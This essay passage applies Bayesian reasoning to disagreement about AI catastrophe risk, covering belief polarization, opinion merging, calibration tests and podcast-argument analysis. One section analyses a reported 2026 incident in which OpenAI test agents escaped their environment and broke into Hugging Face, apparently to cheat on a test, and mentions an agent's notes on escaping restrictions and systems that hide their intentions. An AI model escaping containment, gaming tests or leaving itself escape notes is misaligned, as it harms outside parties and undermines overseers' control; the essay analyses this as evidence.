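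The number 30 is also disputable, because nobody has recorded the failed searches. Many of them may be versions of one bad idea, so they shouldn't necessarily count as 27 separate failures. If the central arguments were among the first that anyone tried, the reader's situation is closer to the example with 5 searches. Sempere's objection is a good reason to trust a collection of convincing arguments less, but we can't treat the collection as strong evidence of safety without knowing how long people searched.

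The same test applies to arguments that AI is safe. AI companies have far more money than the people who warn about them, and they have good reasons to look for reassurance. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that warnings from employees could lead to pauses in data-centre construction and hurt the companies' stock-market listings. According to Nolan, executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that more powerful models also seem better at following users' intentions most of the time. They may be right, but they would have been keen to find such an argument either way. Big Technology also notes that people who warn about AI can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with groups that campaign against it.

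If optimists also searched 30 times and found three convincing arguments, at the same success rates, their failures would count 33 to 1 in favour of danger. Someone who knew about both searches would therefore keep her original estimate of the risk. The strength of each side's evidence depends on how many convincing arguments it found for the effort it made, and neither side has published that.

Reports of incidents have the same problem. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of billions of evaluation and training runs, and by October it had notified more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents. Newspapers don't report runs in which an agent meets a refusal and stops. Anyone who cites the breaches as a reason to worry should therefore ask how many uneventful runs there were for each one. The uneventful runs are less reassuring if some only seemed uneventful,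 as the Medicare breach did until August.

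## Why can the same evidence move two Bayesians differently?

Ann, Ben and Carla each put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%. All three read the same accurate report that an AI system under test did something it had no authority to do. Ann thinks such an incident is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't, because a system that ignores limits in a test will probably ignore them later, when it is harder to stop. Ben thinks it is equally likely either way, because complicated software misbehaves in tests whether or not it will become dangerous. Carla thinks it is only half as likely if a catastrophe is coming, because she expects catastrophe to be avoided when failures show up early and frighten people into fixing the causes.

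| Reader | Likelihood ratio | Odds after the report | Probability after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Ben | 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Carla | 1/2 | 1 to 18 | 5% |

Ann's odds are now eight times Carla's. Two more such reports would make them 512 times Carla's, as long as neither woman treats the later reports as repeats of the first. That is more than the 208-fold gap between the concerned and skeptical groups, even though Ann and Carla started with the same estimate and saw the same news.

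All three applied Bayes' rule correctly. But each reader has to derive a report's likelihood ratio from a theory of how AI systems develop and how people respond when those systems fail. Their theories differed, so the three never had a common prior in Aumann's sense, though comparing their 10% estimates wouldn't have revealed this.

### Can it be rational to move in opposite directions?

Ann and Carla illustrate what psychologists call contrary updating, in which the same data raise one person's credence and lower another's. When two people already disagree and each becomes surer of her own view, this is usually called belief polarization, and many psychologists have treated it as plainly irrational. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that it can follow from ordinary probability theory.

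In one of their examples, two people see that white is winning an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. One believes Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player. The other believes Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is stronger. They agree about the position and about what good chess looks like, and neither has reasoned badly.

Jern and colleagues also worked out when the same data can move two people in opposite directions. They consider two people who agree on how all the factors influence each other and differ only in their priors for the factors that no other factor influences. If those factors can affect the data only through the disputed hypothesis, both people must move in the same direction. They can move in opposite directions if something else affects what the data mean, as the choice of colours does in the chess game.

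With AI, one such factor might be how openly companies report their failures. Suppose Ann and Carla agree on the probability that any given month brings a published report of an AI system exceeding its authority:

| | Companies search for failures and publish them | Companies publish only what they can't hide |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe is coming | 20% | 50% |
| No catastrophe is coming | 50% | 20% |

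The first column describes a world where reports mostly mean that the search is working. The second describes one where only the worst failures become public, and these are more common if AI is dangerous. Ann and Carla both start with a 10% probability of catastrophe and think it is independent of how open companies are. But Ann thinks there is a 10% chance that companies are open, and Carla thinks there is a 90% chance.

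Averaging over the two columns gives Ann a 47% probability of seeing a report if a catastrophe is coming and 23% if it isn't. For Carla, the probabilities are 23% and 47%. After one report, Ann's probability of catastrophe rises to 19% and Carla's falls to 5%, although they agree on every number in the table.

The same approach offers a possible explanation for a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. They showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two fictional studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't, and both groups became more confident in their original views. Jern and colleagues suppose that participants expected researchers' findings to match the researchers' own beliefs, and thought that most researchers disagreed with them. A supporter would then learn little from the study that found no deterrence, because she expected that result whether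 or not the death penalty deters crime, but she would learn a lot from the study that found deterrence. An opponent would learn more from the study that found no deterrence, for the same reason. This shows that the participants could have been rational, but they may still have been biased.

Another study in Jern and colleagues' list is closer to AI. In 1991 the psychologist Scott Plous gave people a description of an averted nuclear catastrophe, and their beliefs about the safety of nuclear power moved apart. The same description could reassure people who already trusted the safeguards, because the safeguards had held, and alarm people who distrusted them, because so much had already gone wrong.

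Simulations in *Bayesian Belief Polarization* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2009) suggest that such cases are relatively common within the class of models studied. *Rational Irrationality* applies similar models to beliefs about climate change and fits them to experimental data. We can't tell from either paper how much of the disagreement about AI has this cause, because nobody has measured the background beliefs that would produce it.

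Not everyone who polarizes can claim to be doing so rationally. A Bayesian's possible posteriors average to her prior, so she can't predict which way she will move, as *Rational Polarization* points out. (The paper rejects the standard Bayesian assumptions to argue that even predictable polarization can be rational.) If a report would lower Carla from 10% to 5%, a month without one has to raise her to 14%. Ann, who rises to 19% after a report, has to fall to 7% after a quiet month. Anyone who is reassured by a report must therefore be more worried by a quiet month, because no consistent set of likelihoods would let her be reassured by both.

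### Will enough evidence bring them together?

Bayesians traditionally answer worries about different priors by saying that enough shared evidence will make the priors irrelevant. The best-known mathematical basis for this answer is a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Unlike Aumann's theorem, which is about people with the same prior and different evidence, theirs is about people with different priors and the same evidence.

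Suppose two people watch the same endless stream of data, and neither assigns probability zero to anything the other considers possible. QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* proves that each can be certain their forecasts of everything still to come will get arbitrarily close, however much their initial probabilities differ.

The lecture illustrates merging with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. A skeptic starts by giving heads a probability of 11%, and an optimist gives it 89%. After 600 simulated tosses, their forecasts for the next toss are about 63.5% and 64.7%, but they still disagree about longer sequences. The largest difference between their probabilities for any future event falls from 99 percentage points at the start to 23 at the end.

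The skeptic's and the optimist's opinions don't merge if the skeptic is certain that the coin lands heads 40% of the time and the optimist is certain that it's 60%. Any finite run of tosses is possible on both views, so neither has to change their mind. The same problem arises in an argument about AI if someone gives catastrophe a probability of exactly zero.

Most people who argue about AI don't go that far, so the theorem seems to apply to them, but it puts no limit on how long agreement can take. Two people who disagree about whether a catastrophe will happen by 2100 can be confident that they will agree once that year has passed, but that doesn't help anyone who has to make a decision now.

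The theorem also guarantees agreement about future data, but not about which explanation of the data is correct. Suppose that Ann and Carla watch for many years and reports appear in half of all months. Both now put the probability of a report next month at 50%. But two combinations in their table give that probability: a catastrophe is coming and companies are secretive, or no catastrophe is coming and companies are open. Ann originally gave each combination a probability of 9%, while Carla gave 1% to the first and 81% to the second. The data fit both equally well, so Ann ends up at 50% for catastrophe and Carla at 1.2%. They both started at 10%, and until a catastrophe either happens or becomes impossible, more monthly counts will not bring them closer.

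That example depends on two cells being exactly equal. If one were 50% and the other 45%, people could learn which was right from the long-run frequency of reports. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that they may not be able to if they are even slightly unsure of the numbers in the table.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' simplest model, the world is in state A or B, and each observation is either *a* or *b*. The standard assumption is that everyone knows how often *a* appears in each state, for example 70% of the time in A and 30% in B. After enough observations, the frequency reveals the state. Acemoglu and colleagues instead let each person give most of her credence to frequencies very close to 70% in A and 30% in B, and a little to every other frequency. She still learns how often *a* really appears. But to infer the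 state, she must compare how probable she initially thought that frequency was in A and in B. More observations can't correct this comparison, because there is only one long-run frequency to observe.

Their main result is that for every standard model there is a kind of uncertainty that, however little of it is added, leaves both people almost certain that they will disagree substantially forever. Each is nearly sure that they will learn the truth and the other won't. Whether this happens depends on the kind of uncertainty. In a leading example, it depends on how quickly a person's credence falls for frequencies further from the expected one. Agreement still holds if credence falls as fast as in the normal distribution, but not if it falls slowly, as in the Pareto distribution. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that two people can agree closely for a long time and then disagree again as they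 begin to rely on finer details of the data.

When people are unsure what a signal means, getting more of it can even move their beliefs in the opposite direction. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a university president who hears that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. A candidate for promotion with three articles there looks good to her, and one with five looks better. But 2,000 articles would make her doubt what she had heard about the journal. Similarly, a few reports of AI agents breaking rules might raise someone's estimate of the risk, but thousands of reports without serious harm might convince her that companies had begun to report trivial cases.

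The result shows that agreement can fail even under very mild conditions. The argument about AI doesn't depend on the conditions being that mild, because nobody knows even roughly how often tested systems would misbehave in a world headed for catastrophe.

### Readings of the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Commentators largely agree that this happened, but they differ widely in how they describe the kind of event it was.

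The careers organisation 80,000 Hours sees the attack as a sign that people are losing control of AI agents. Its *'Warning shots' for AI* includes a detailed timeline of the attack and warns that future harms could be far more serious. Torr, a researcher, told Scientific American that unforeseen events of this sort will become increasingly common, and that some companies may have been less forthcoming than OpenAI and Hugging Face.

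Other writers think the event reveals more about OpenAI than about AI. In *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, the security company Recorded Future says security leaders should be alert, but not for the reasons OpenAI suggests, and that inflated claims obscure how AI is changing the threats they face. A newsletter, *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, stresses that OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking abilities at the time. It quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI contractor, who called the press coverage abysmal.

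OpenAI's account supports part of each reading. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges both that the models were operating under reduced safeguards and that their actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. According to Scientific American, the company concluded that it needed to improve its models' alignment as well as its protections and monitoring during tests.

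We can split the event into three parts to see where these readings differ: the agents attacked an outside company, OpenAI failed to stop them, and people responded in some way. Each part has its own likelihood ratio, given the parts before it, and multiplying the three gives the ratio for the whole event. Ann might give the parts ratios of 2, 2 and 1, which multiply to 4. Ben might give 1 to each. Carla might give 1, 1 and 1/2, because she expects the attack to lead to better safeguards.

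The reduced safeguards matter for the first part. Suppose a fully safeguarded model has a 30% chance of attacking an outsider if a catastrophe is coming and a 10% chance if it isn't, a ratio of 3. If the model has fewer safeguards and is being tested on its hacking skills, an attack is more likely in both cases, say 90% and 60%, and the ratio falls to 1.5. So the newsletter is right that the circumstances weaken the evidence, but they don't remove it, because OpenAI didn't assign its models to attack Hugging Face.

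"Governance failure" is less reassuring than it may sound, because an existential catastrophe could also begin with a company that fails to contain or monitor its systems. If such failures are more common in worlds headed for catastrophe, blaming OpenAI instead of its models only moves the evidence from the first part to the second. To end up with a ratio of 1, a skeptic also has to believe that bad governance in a test is weak evidence about governance when the stakes are higher. That may be true, since companies often tighten their rules after an embarrassment, but it requires a separate argument.

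The agents' motive is ambiguous too. *The Hugging Face Incident*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an AI that was trying to cheat on a test and thought Hugging Face might have the answers. Someone who expects training to produce systems that pursue a high score by any means would see this as an early case of the problem. But we would also expect cheating from a system that cares only about the test and would never try to take over anything.

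Carla's reading depends on people noticing failures and reacting to them. The timeline from 80,000 Hours gives her little support on the first point. Hugging Face shut out the last agents on 13 July, but OpenAI discovered the attack only after 19 July, when a different group of agents set off an alarm. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* is more encouraging for her, since it celebrates a letter that partly reunites the leading AI companies with people who want to pause AI. She would still need some evidence that such letters lead to safer systems.

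New facts can change the ratio by helping to show whether the attack was a freak accident. Platformer, arguing against dismissing such events, cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's restrictions. Reuters couldn't establish whether the notes were connected with the attack. Ann has a second piece of evidence if they weren't, but otherwise she has mostly learned more about the first.

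### What podcast guests disagree about

People who interpret the attack differently seem to disagree less about what happened than about what it leads to. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found the same for arguments about AI risk in general, in a much larger comparison. It analysed nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which appeared between April 2018 and March 2026 and include long interviews with many of the best-known people on both sides.

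They used language models to do the reading. Two models independently summarised each guest's views on AI and broke them into conclusions and supporting premises, and a third compared their work and made the final decision. The models also sorted each premise into one of five types:

- a fact about the present or past
- a forecast
- a claim about causes
- a definition
- a value judgement

This produced 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Matching every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one gives 9,222 pairs, and Koçak and colleagues left out 40 in which the same person held both. For the other 9,182, the models first checked whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions, and classified 7,526 pairs, or 82%, as inconsistent. The models then looked for the premises that conflicted and marked some conflicts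 as roots, meaning they would remain even if the two sides settled the others.

If people disagreed about everything equally, each type of premise would appear among the roots about as often as it appears in the arguments. It doesn't:

| Type of premise | Average share of premises | Average share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
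| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Beliefs about causes and forecasts together account for about two thirds of the roots of disagreement. A Bayesian gets her likelihoods from these beliefs, so the result fits the idea that people interpret the same facts differently. Values play a larger part in arguments about AI companions, where people disagree about what counts as a real relationship.

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, whose estimates are near opposite ends of the range, show how the same evidence can move two people differently. The models found seven conflicts between their views, three of them root conflicts. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so that engineers can add protections along the way, and he thinks good AI systems can be used against bad ones. He also says that new technologies have always led to countermeasures. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep changing themselves and thinks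 that an existential catastrophe allows no second chance. A failed test is therefore an ordinary step towards a safer design on LeCun's theory, while on Yampolskiy's, fixing the failure gives little assurance about the next system, which may be able to get around the fix.

The third root also shows that the sorting is uncertain. The models classed it as factual, but the dispute is about whether the history of countermeasures applies to a danger that nobody could recover from. The same sentence from Yampolskiy, that there is no second chance, appears in one conflict classed as causal and another classed as factual. If many of the other factual conflicts are like this, disagreement about current facts is even rarer than 19%.

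Two doctoral students compared 200 of the extracted arguments with summaries that language models had written, and accepted 196 without reservation. They didn't check how the models later classified the conflicts. The models also inferred premises that speakers had left unstated, including more than 40% of the value judgements.

The podcast's guests don't represent experts in general, and what they say in an interview may not be what convinced them. The 9,182 pairs all come from 193 conclusions, so they contain much less information than 9,182 independent pairs would. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this in their margins of error, and the differences in the table are still too large to be chance. Most of the paired speakers never debated each other, so some of the conflicts might disappear if they asked each other a few questions.

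### Can evidence settle an unprecedented question?

Koçak and colleagues are fairly hopeful about disagreements of this kind, because people can check forecasts as events unfold and research can test causal claims. A 2026 essay, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, argues that this hope is mistaken in the case of AI catastrophe, even for ideal Bayesians with unlimited computing power.

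The essay calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks lead to nearly the same value given the evidence. The probability of a huge asteroid impact is canonical, because everyone accepts the same physics and routine observations of orbits bear directly on the question. With AI, a theory that predicts catastrophe and a theory that predicts safety can both fit everything that has happened so far. The likelihood ratio between them is then about 1, so each person keeps her prior.

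When new evidence does change people's views, it may move them further apart, according to the essay. If a company's new model finds many software vulnerabilities, people using one framework see proof that capabilities are outrunning control, while people using another see a warning that will bring regulation in time. The gap between them narrows after some events and widens after others, so their views don't steadily converge.

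The essay models each framework as a programming language and gives higher priors to theories that are shorter in that language. A catastrophe may be simple to describe in one language and complicated in another. The length of the program needed to translate between the languages limits how far the two frameworks' odds can differ, with each bit of translation in either direction allowing another doubling. This limit is very loose, since eight bits, the length of a single typed character, would allow the 208-fold gap between the concerned and skeptical groups.

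One reply to the essay is that an unprecedented event can still be knowable. Aliens whose planet had never been hit by a meteor could still use physics to work out what would happen if a Moon-sized object were heading towards them. According to the reply, ordinary knowledge of algorithms, economics and politics already contains more than enough evidence for an ideal reasoner to overcome any prior about AI. People who argue about AI catastrophe appeal to theories about how the world works, and others can test those theories against everything else they know.

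The essay's defence is that everyone accepts the physics of meteors, whereas people dispute the mechanism in the case of AI. More data or computing power won't help settle this dispute if the competing theories predict the same data.

This is logically correct, but it assumes that the best theories on each side predict the same data. Anyone can make a theory of catastrophe fit all the evidence so far by adding "and then everything goes wrong" to a good theory of the present, but actual theories usually make further predictions. Suppose a yearly measurement of how AI systems behave has a 70% chance of producing a certain result under a theory of danger, and a 50% chance under a theory of safety. If that result occurs every year, and the results are independent under each theory, sixteen years of it would multiply the odds in favor of the theory of danger by more than 208.

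The essay claims that even a thousand years of safe AI would not wash out the priors. That can't be right for anyone who expects the catastrophe, if it comes, to come by a certain date. If Ann spreads her 10% evenly over the years to 2100, her estimate should fall to about 5% once half of those years have passed without a catastrophe. The claim is more plausible for the present, since someone who expects danger only from systems more capable than people will learn little from humanity surviving before such systems exist.

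The two groups can still come to agree if some events move them further apart. If each event shifts the gap between them by one doubling, and 40% of events widen it while 60% narrow it, the current gap of 7.7 doublings would disappear after about 39 events on average. If most events widen the gap, it will tend to grow, and nobody knows which is the case for AI.

The essay also argues that no test on a finite stretch of history can always show whether a loss of humanity's potential is permanent, because recovery might come later. Two people may therefore calculate the probabilities of slightly different events. This problem affects "permanent loss of control" but not "human extinction by 2100".

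The essay suggests looking for events that both sides agree must come before a catastrophe, and agreeing beforehand on the direction in which each event should move their estimates. Its example is an AI system that acquires $100 million worth of illicit computing resources on its own. Such an agreement would have stopped Ann and Carla from moving in opposite directions after the same report. But agreeing on the direction, or even on the exact likelihood ratio, wouldn't necessarily bring two people's estimates together soon. If both groups from 2023 saw an event that they considered a thousand times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't, the skeptical group would go from 0.12% to 55%, and the concerned group from 20% to 99.6%.

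## Do people who call themselves Bayesians follow the method?

Ann and Carla disagree even though both follow Bayes' rule exactly, but real people who disagree about AI may not be following it. Nobody knows the true risk, so we can't check their estimates against it, but we can see some mistakes from a person's estimates alone.

The most obvious departures from the method are probabilities that contradict each other. A participant in a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk recalled answers that gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, even though anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. It is harder to notice when someone changes an estimate in a way that Bayes' rule doesn't allow.

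### Predictable changes of mind

A Bayesian's credence today must equal the average of the credences she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Carlsmith's 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* applies this to people who aren't worried yet but can foresee that they will be once they encounter a much better AI system.

Suppose a woman puts the risk at 1%, and knows that she would put it at 25% if she saw an AI system run a company unaided for a year. Then

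1% = P(advance) × 25% + P(no advance) × (her credence without the advance)

The last term can't be negative, so she can't give the advance more than a 4% chance. If she thinks it has a 50% chance, her estimate today should already be at least 12.5%. She can't keep all three numbers, so she has to raise today's estimate, give the advance a smaller chance, or decide that it should worry her less. The rule doesn't determine which of these is right.

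Nobody should give more than a 1 in *x* chance that her credence will ever grow *x*-fold. Someone at the skeptical group's median of 0.12% should give at most a 0.6% chance of ever reaching the concerned group's 20%. Carlsmith's own example is Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002%. Someone with that estimate should give at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of ever reaching 1%. Carlsmith adds that Thorstad also doubts whether it makes sense to estimate AI risk at all.

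The limit applies equally to people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone at 95% has a 5% credence in survival, so she can give at most a 10% chance to ever being at 50% or lower. But a concerned forecaster at 20% already thinks there is an 80% chance that no catastrophe will happen, so she can give a probability of up to about 80% that the evidence will one day bring her down to the skeptics' 0.12%. A skeptic at 0.12% can't expect to move up to 20%.

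The rule applies only to the average change in a Bayesian's confidence, though people often shorten it to "a Bayesian can't predict which way she will move". Carlsmith imagines someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. She is 99% sure that she will become slightly more confident, and this balances the 1% chance that her confidence will collapse. People should usually expect new evidence to favour what they already believe, so someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely should expect to become less worried over time.

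There are exceptions, and Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the examples. A man in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, he will see a sign saying so after the first mile. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill him. His risk of death is 8%, and he is 80% sure that it will rise to 10% when he passes the first mile and sees no sign. A skeptic who thinks that powerful AI will probably arrive and will probably turn out fine is in a similar position. She should expect to become more worried as it approaches, so her growing concern doesn't show that she was wrong before. But the missing sign raises the man's risk only from 8% to 10%, so he would need other evidence to justify a jump to 50%.

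Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. His 2021 estimate of 5% included a 65% chance that the relevant AI systems would become feasible by 2070, which implied a risk of about 8% if they did. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that by billions of machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion. Soon afterwards he more than doubled his estimate, a change he should have considered less than 50% likely in 2021. He accepts that new evidence might justify part of the rise, but is inclined to say that he was just wrong.

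He suspects that such mistakes come from imagining the future too abstractly. Suppose a woman gives an 80% chance to a future model being "scary smart", and puts the risk of doom at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so her overall estimate is 18%. When the model arrives and is as smart as she feared, her estimate jumps to 50%. If 50% is the right reaction, her original estimate should have been 42%. A bookmaker could profit from the inconsistency, at least in theory. Before the model arrives, the bookmaker gets her to agree that, if it is scary smart, she will sell him a ticket for $30 that pays $100 in the event of doom. She agrees because she expects to value the ticket at $20 by then, but she ends up valuing it at $50.

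The rule covers only later credences that a person trusts. A man with a phobia of flying knows that his estimate of the chance of a crash will jump when he boards the plane, but he has no reason to raise it today. Carlsmith usually trusts his later self, who will have more data, and he thinks this should apply just as much if his later self turns out to be calmer. A skeptic can reply that an impressive machine will frighten her and that she will be wrong to be afraid. But then she can't treat that fear as a reason to change her mind when it comes.

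The test works best if people write down beforehand how they would react to particular events, but hardly anyone does. Usually we only see an estimate jump, and can't tell whether the person received surprising evidence, gave a bad estimate before, or is giving one now. Carlsmith recommends that people who find their old estimate far too low say "oops" and raise it at once, instead of keeping the new one low to look consistent.

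### How much should an estimate move?

Another test needs only the estimates themselves. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin start from the idea that a Bayesian who keeps changing her mind should, on average, also be getting surer. They measure her movement by squaring each change in her credence and adding up the squares. They measure her uncertainty at any moment by p(1 − p), where p is her credence. This is largest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and it falls to zero at 0% and 100%. For any Bayesian,

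expected movement = expected fall in p(1 − p)

Their example is someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and estimates the chance that both land heads:

| Tosses | Credence in two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The four rows average 3/16. Her uncertainty starts at 0.25 × 0.75, which is also 3/16, and always ends at zero.

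The proof takes one line of algebra. If her credence goes from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

A Bayesian whose probability is p expects q to equal p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. It is positive on average for someone whose probability tends to drift back towards 50%.

For a Bayesian who starts at 10%, the expected movement (the sum of the squared changes in her probability) until the question is settled is 0.09. A jump to 40% and back adds up to twice that. One such jump doesn't prove she made a mistake, since some Bayesians will move more than expected by chance, but Augenblick and Rabin show that she has at most a 5% chance of exceeding a total of 1.64. Eleven moves between 10% and 50% would exceed that total.

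Some people who think about AI risk may give estimates that vary with what they happen to be thinking about. Carlsmith says that on some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others the story of a coordinated AI coup sounds pretty specific. He relays Grace's suggestion that people can hold only part of their evidence in mind at once, so the number they give depends on which part that is. If so, a person's beliefs may be steadier than her answers, and any single answer is a poor guide to them.

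This test is weak for estimates close to zero, because squaring small changes makes them much smaller. Someone who starts at 0.12% could move between 0.12% and 1% about 300 times before the sum of her squared changes reached the level to which Augenblick and Rabin's simplest limit gives a 5% chance. The rule about *x*-fold increases is far stricter here, because it gives each rise from 0.12% to 1% a chance of at most 12%. Two such rises, with a return to 0.12% in between, therefore have a chance of at most 1.4%.

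Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to 593,218 estimates that 3,408 forecasters made about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' credences moved 20% more than their falling uncertainty justified. Forecasters who moved their credences too much in the first half of a year also tended to do so in the second half, so this seems to be a persistent habit of particular forecasters. Random error from careless reporting would have to be implausibly large to explain the result. Prices on a large sports-betting market were much closer to the Bayesian standard, moving about 5% too much.

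People who disagree about AI often accuse each other of clinging to their views whatever happens. In Augenblick and Rabin's models, people change their beliefs too little when they cling to a first impression or react too weakly to evidence, and too much when they overreact or forget earlier evidence. The forecasters as a group made the second kind of mistake. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that the same people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If this carries over to AI, people make too much of each week's news but would change their beliefs too little if something decisive happened.

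Nobody seems to have run the movement test on estimates of AI risk, so we don't know whether the geopolitical result carries over. The test would be hard to run because a thousand people who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe are all forecasting the same event, and the same surprises would throw off all their estimates. The geopolitical test had 291 questions, which resolved within a few years.

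The test also can't detect every mistake. Augenblick and Rabin point out that a person who reasons correctly from a wrong idea of what the evidence means will pass. Ann and Carla would both pass.

### Why a shifting timeline proves nothing by itself

Critics like to point out that someone's predicted date for human-level AI keeps moving. Suppose a forecaster's expected date goes from 2045 to 2032, then to 2040, then to 2029 over several years. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no such sequence of expected values, however erratic it looks, is unlikely for a Bayesian unless we know more about what she thinks possible. Dates lack the limits of zero and one that give a natural scale for judging how big a change in probability is.

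Whether these changes are unusual for a Bayesian depends on how uncertain she was at the start, which we don't know. The movement in her expected date, which is the sum of the squared changes, is 13² + 8² + 11² = 354 squared years. For a Bayesian, the expected movement can't be more than the initial variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. If she began with a standard deviation of 20 years, the variance was 400 and her changes are unremarkable. If she began with a standard deviation of 5 years, the variance was 25, and a Bayesian would have at most a 7% chance of so much movement.

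Forecasters usually publish a single date with no measure of spread. That date is often a median, and this result doesn't apply to medians. To test forecasters, a critic should repeatedly ask them for the probability that human-level AI will arrive by a fixed year, such as 2040.

### Counting opposite results as support

Opposite results of a test can't both count as reassuring, just as Carla couldn't count both a report and a quiet month as reassuring. Carlsmith recalls overhearing a worried person break this rule in a 2018 conversation about whether training might produce systems with unintended goals. The person would let empirical evidence increase his worry but would accept "only a priori arguments for comfort", meaning arguments that don't rest on observation.

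Suppose this person puts the risk at 20% and is waiting for an audit of a new model. He thinks the result is equally likely to be alarming or reassuring. If an alarming result would raise his estimate to 30% and a reassuring one would leave it at 20%, his expected estimate after the audit is 25%. He should either move to 25% now or let a reassuring result lower his estimate to 10%.

Worried people can partly defend giving little weight to reassuring evidence. Some theories of AI risk predict that everything will look fine until shortly before the catastrophe, perhaps because a capable system would hide its intentions. Carlsmith accepts that some dangers give little warning. On such a theory, a clean audit is weak evidence of safety because it was likely whether the system was safe or dangerous. But if a test has only two possible results and one is equally likely in both cases, so is the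 other. Someone who ignores clean audits for this reason must also ignore alarming ones, unless he changes his theory.

Carlsmith describes a skeptical reaction, "it's not real AI if you can actually do it", which he thinks may be fading. If a skeptic takes a machine's failure at some task as a sign that AI is limited, she can't take its success as a sign that the task never required intelligence. Suppose she puts the risk at 1%, and would lower it to 0.5% after a failure but leave it at 1% after a success. If she thinks both outcomes are equally likely, her estimate should already be 0.75%, the average of the two.

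She also has a partial defence. When AI succeeds at a task, people can learn that the task was a worse measure than they had thought, as many did when computers beat the best chess players. She can legitimately draw this conclusion if she then treats similar tasks the same way, including those AI fails at.

These are an offhand remark and a general impression, so they don't show how common the error is on either side. It would be easy to find out by asking people, before the results of an important test are known, what they would conclude from each possible result.

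### How the question changes the answer

All these tests assume that a person has a credence and reports it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys of the public, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% when people were asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million when they were asked for odds. The two versions also gave different example probabilities, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed to the gap.

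Whatever the cause, the odds implied by the two answers differ by a factor of nearly 800,000, or more than 19 doublings, while the concerned and skeptical groups are 7.7 doublings apart. People whose answers change that much with the wording don't seem to have a prior to update with Bayes' rule. But most of them had probably never thought about the question, and people who have studied AI risk for years may have firmer opinions.

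A critic of the 2022 tournament suggested that anchoring affected the experts too, meaning that numbers they had just seen pulled their own estimates towards them. The briefing on AI risk listed seven earlier forecasts or surveys. Four gave 5%, and the others gave 10%, 0 to 10%, and 0.05%. The experts' median for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%. According to the critic, the experts were afraid to stray far from 5%, while the superforecasters were better at resisting its influence.

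The superforecasters had the same list and gave a median of 0.38%, so the list can't explain the difference between the groups unless one group was more easily influenced than the other. Anchoring may also make estimates too low. One participant, who had put extinction at 22%, suspected that others saw 10% as the highest respectable estimate and didn't want to exceed it.

Moving towards other people's numbers isn't always a mistake, either. An ideal Bayesian who sees seven informed forecasts treats them as evidence, as Ben does when Ann announces her 80%, but discounts them if the forecasters largely copied each other or belong to one community. Anchoring is an error only if a person would have moved as far for an uninformative number. Researchers could test this by giving randomly chosen experts different lists, some including numbers that plainly have nothing to do with AI.

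### Calculations that nobody can do

Even someone who tried to pass every test could not follow the method fully, because she couldn't draw every conclusion that follows from what she knows. This limit matters for AI because training a model is a calculation. An ideal Bayesian who knew the program, the data and the random numbers could work out how a new model would behave without building it. Human researchers have to train the model and see. Much of what they count as new evidence about AI is therefore the result of a calculation they couldn't do themselves.

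She must also start with every possible hypothesis. Nobody can list them all, so real people group the ones they haven't thought of under "something else". This breaks the calculation, because Bayes' rule needs the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and nobody can say how likely an observation is if something unimagined is true. Carlsmith admits that when he first thought about AI, part of him failed to imagine that people could talk to a smart enough system and be understood. Someone who had divided all her credence among theories in which AI needed hyper-precise instructions could not have used Bayes' rule to work out how to divide it again after seeing the first good chatbot.

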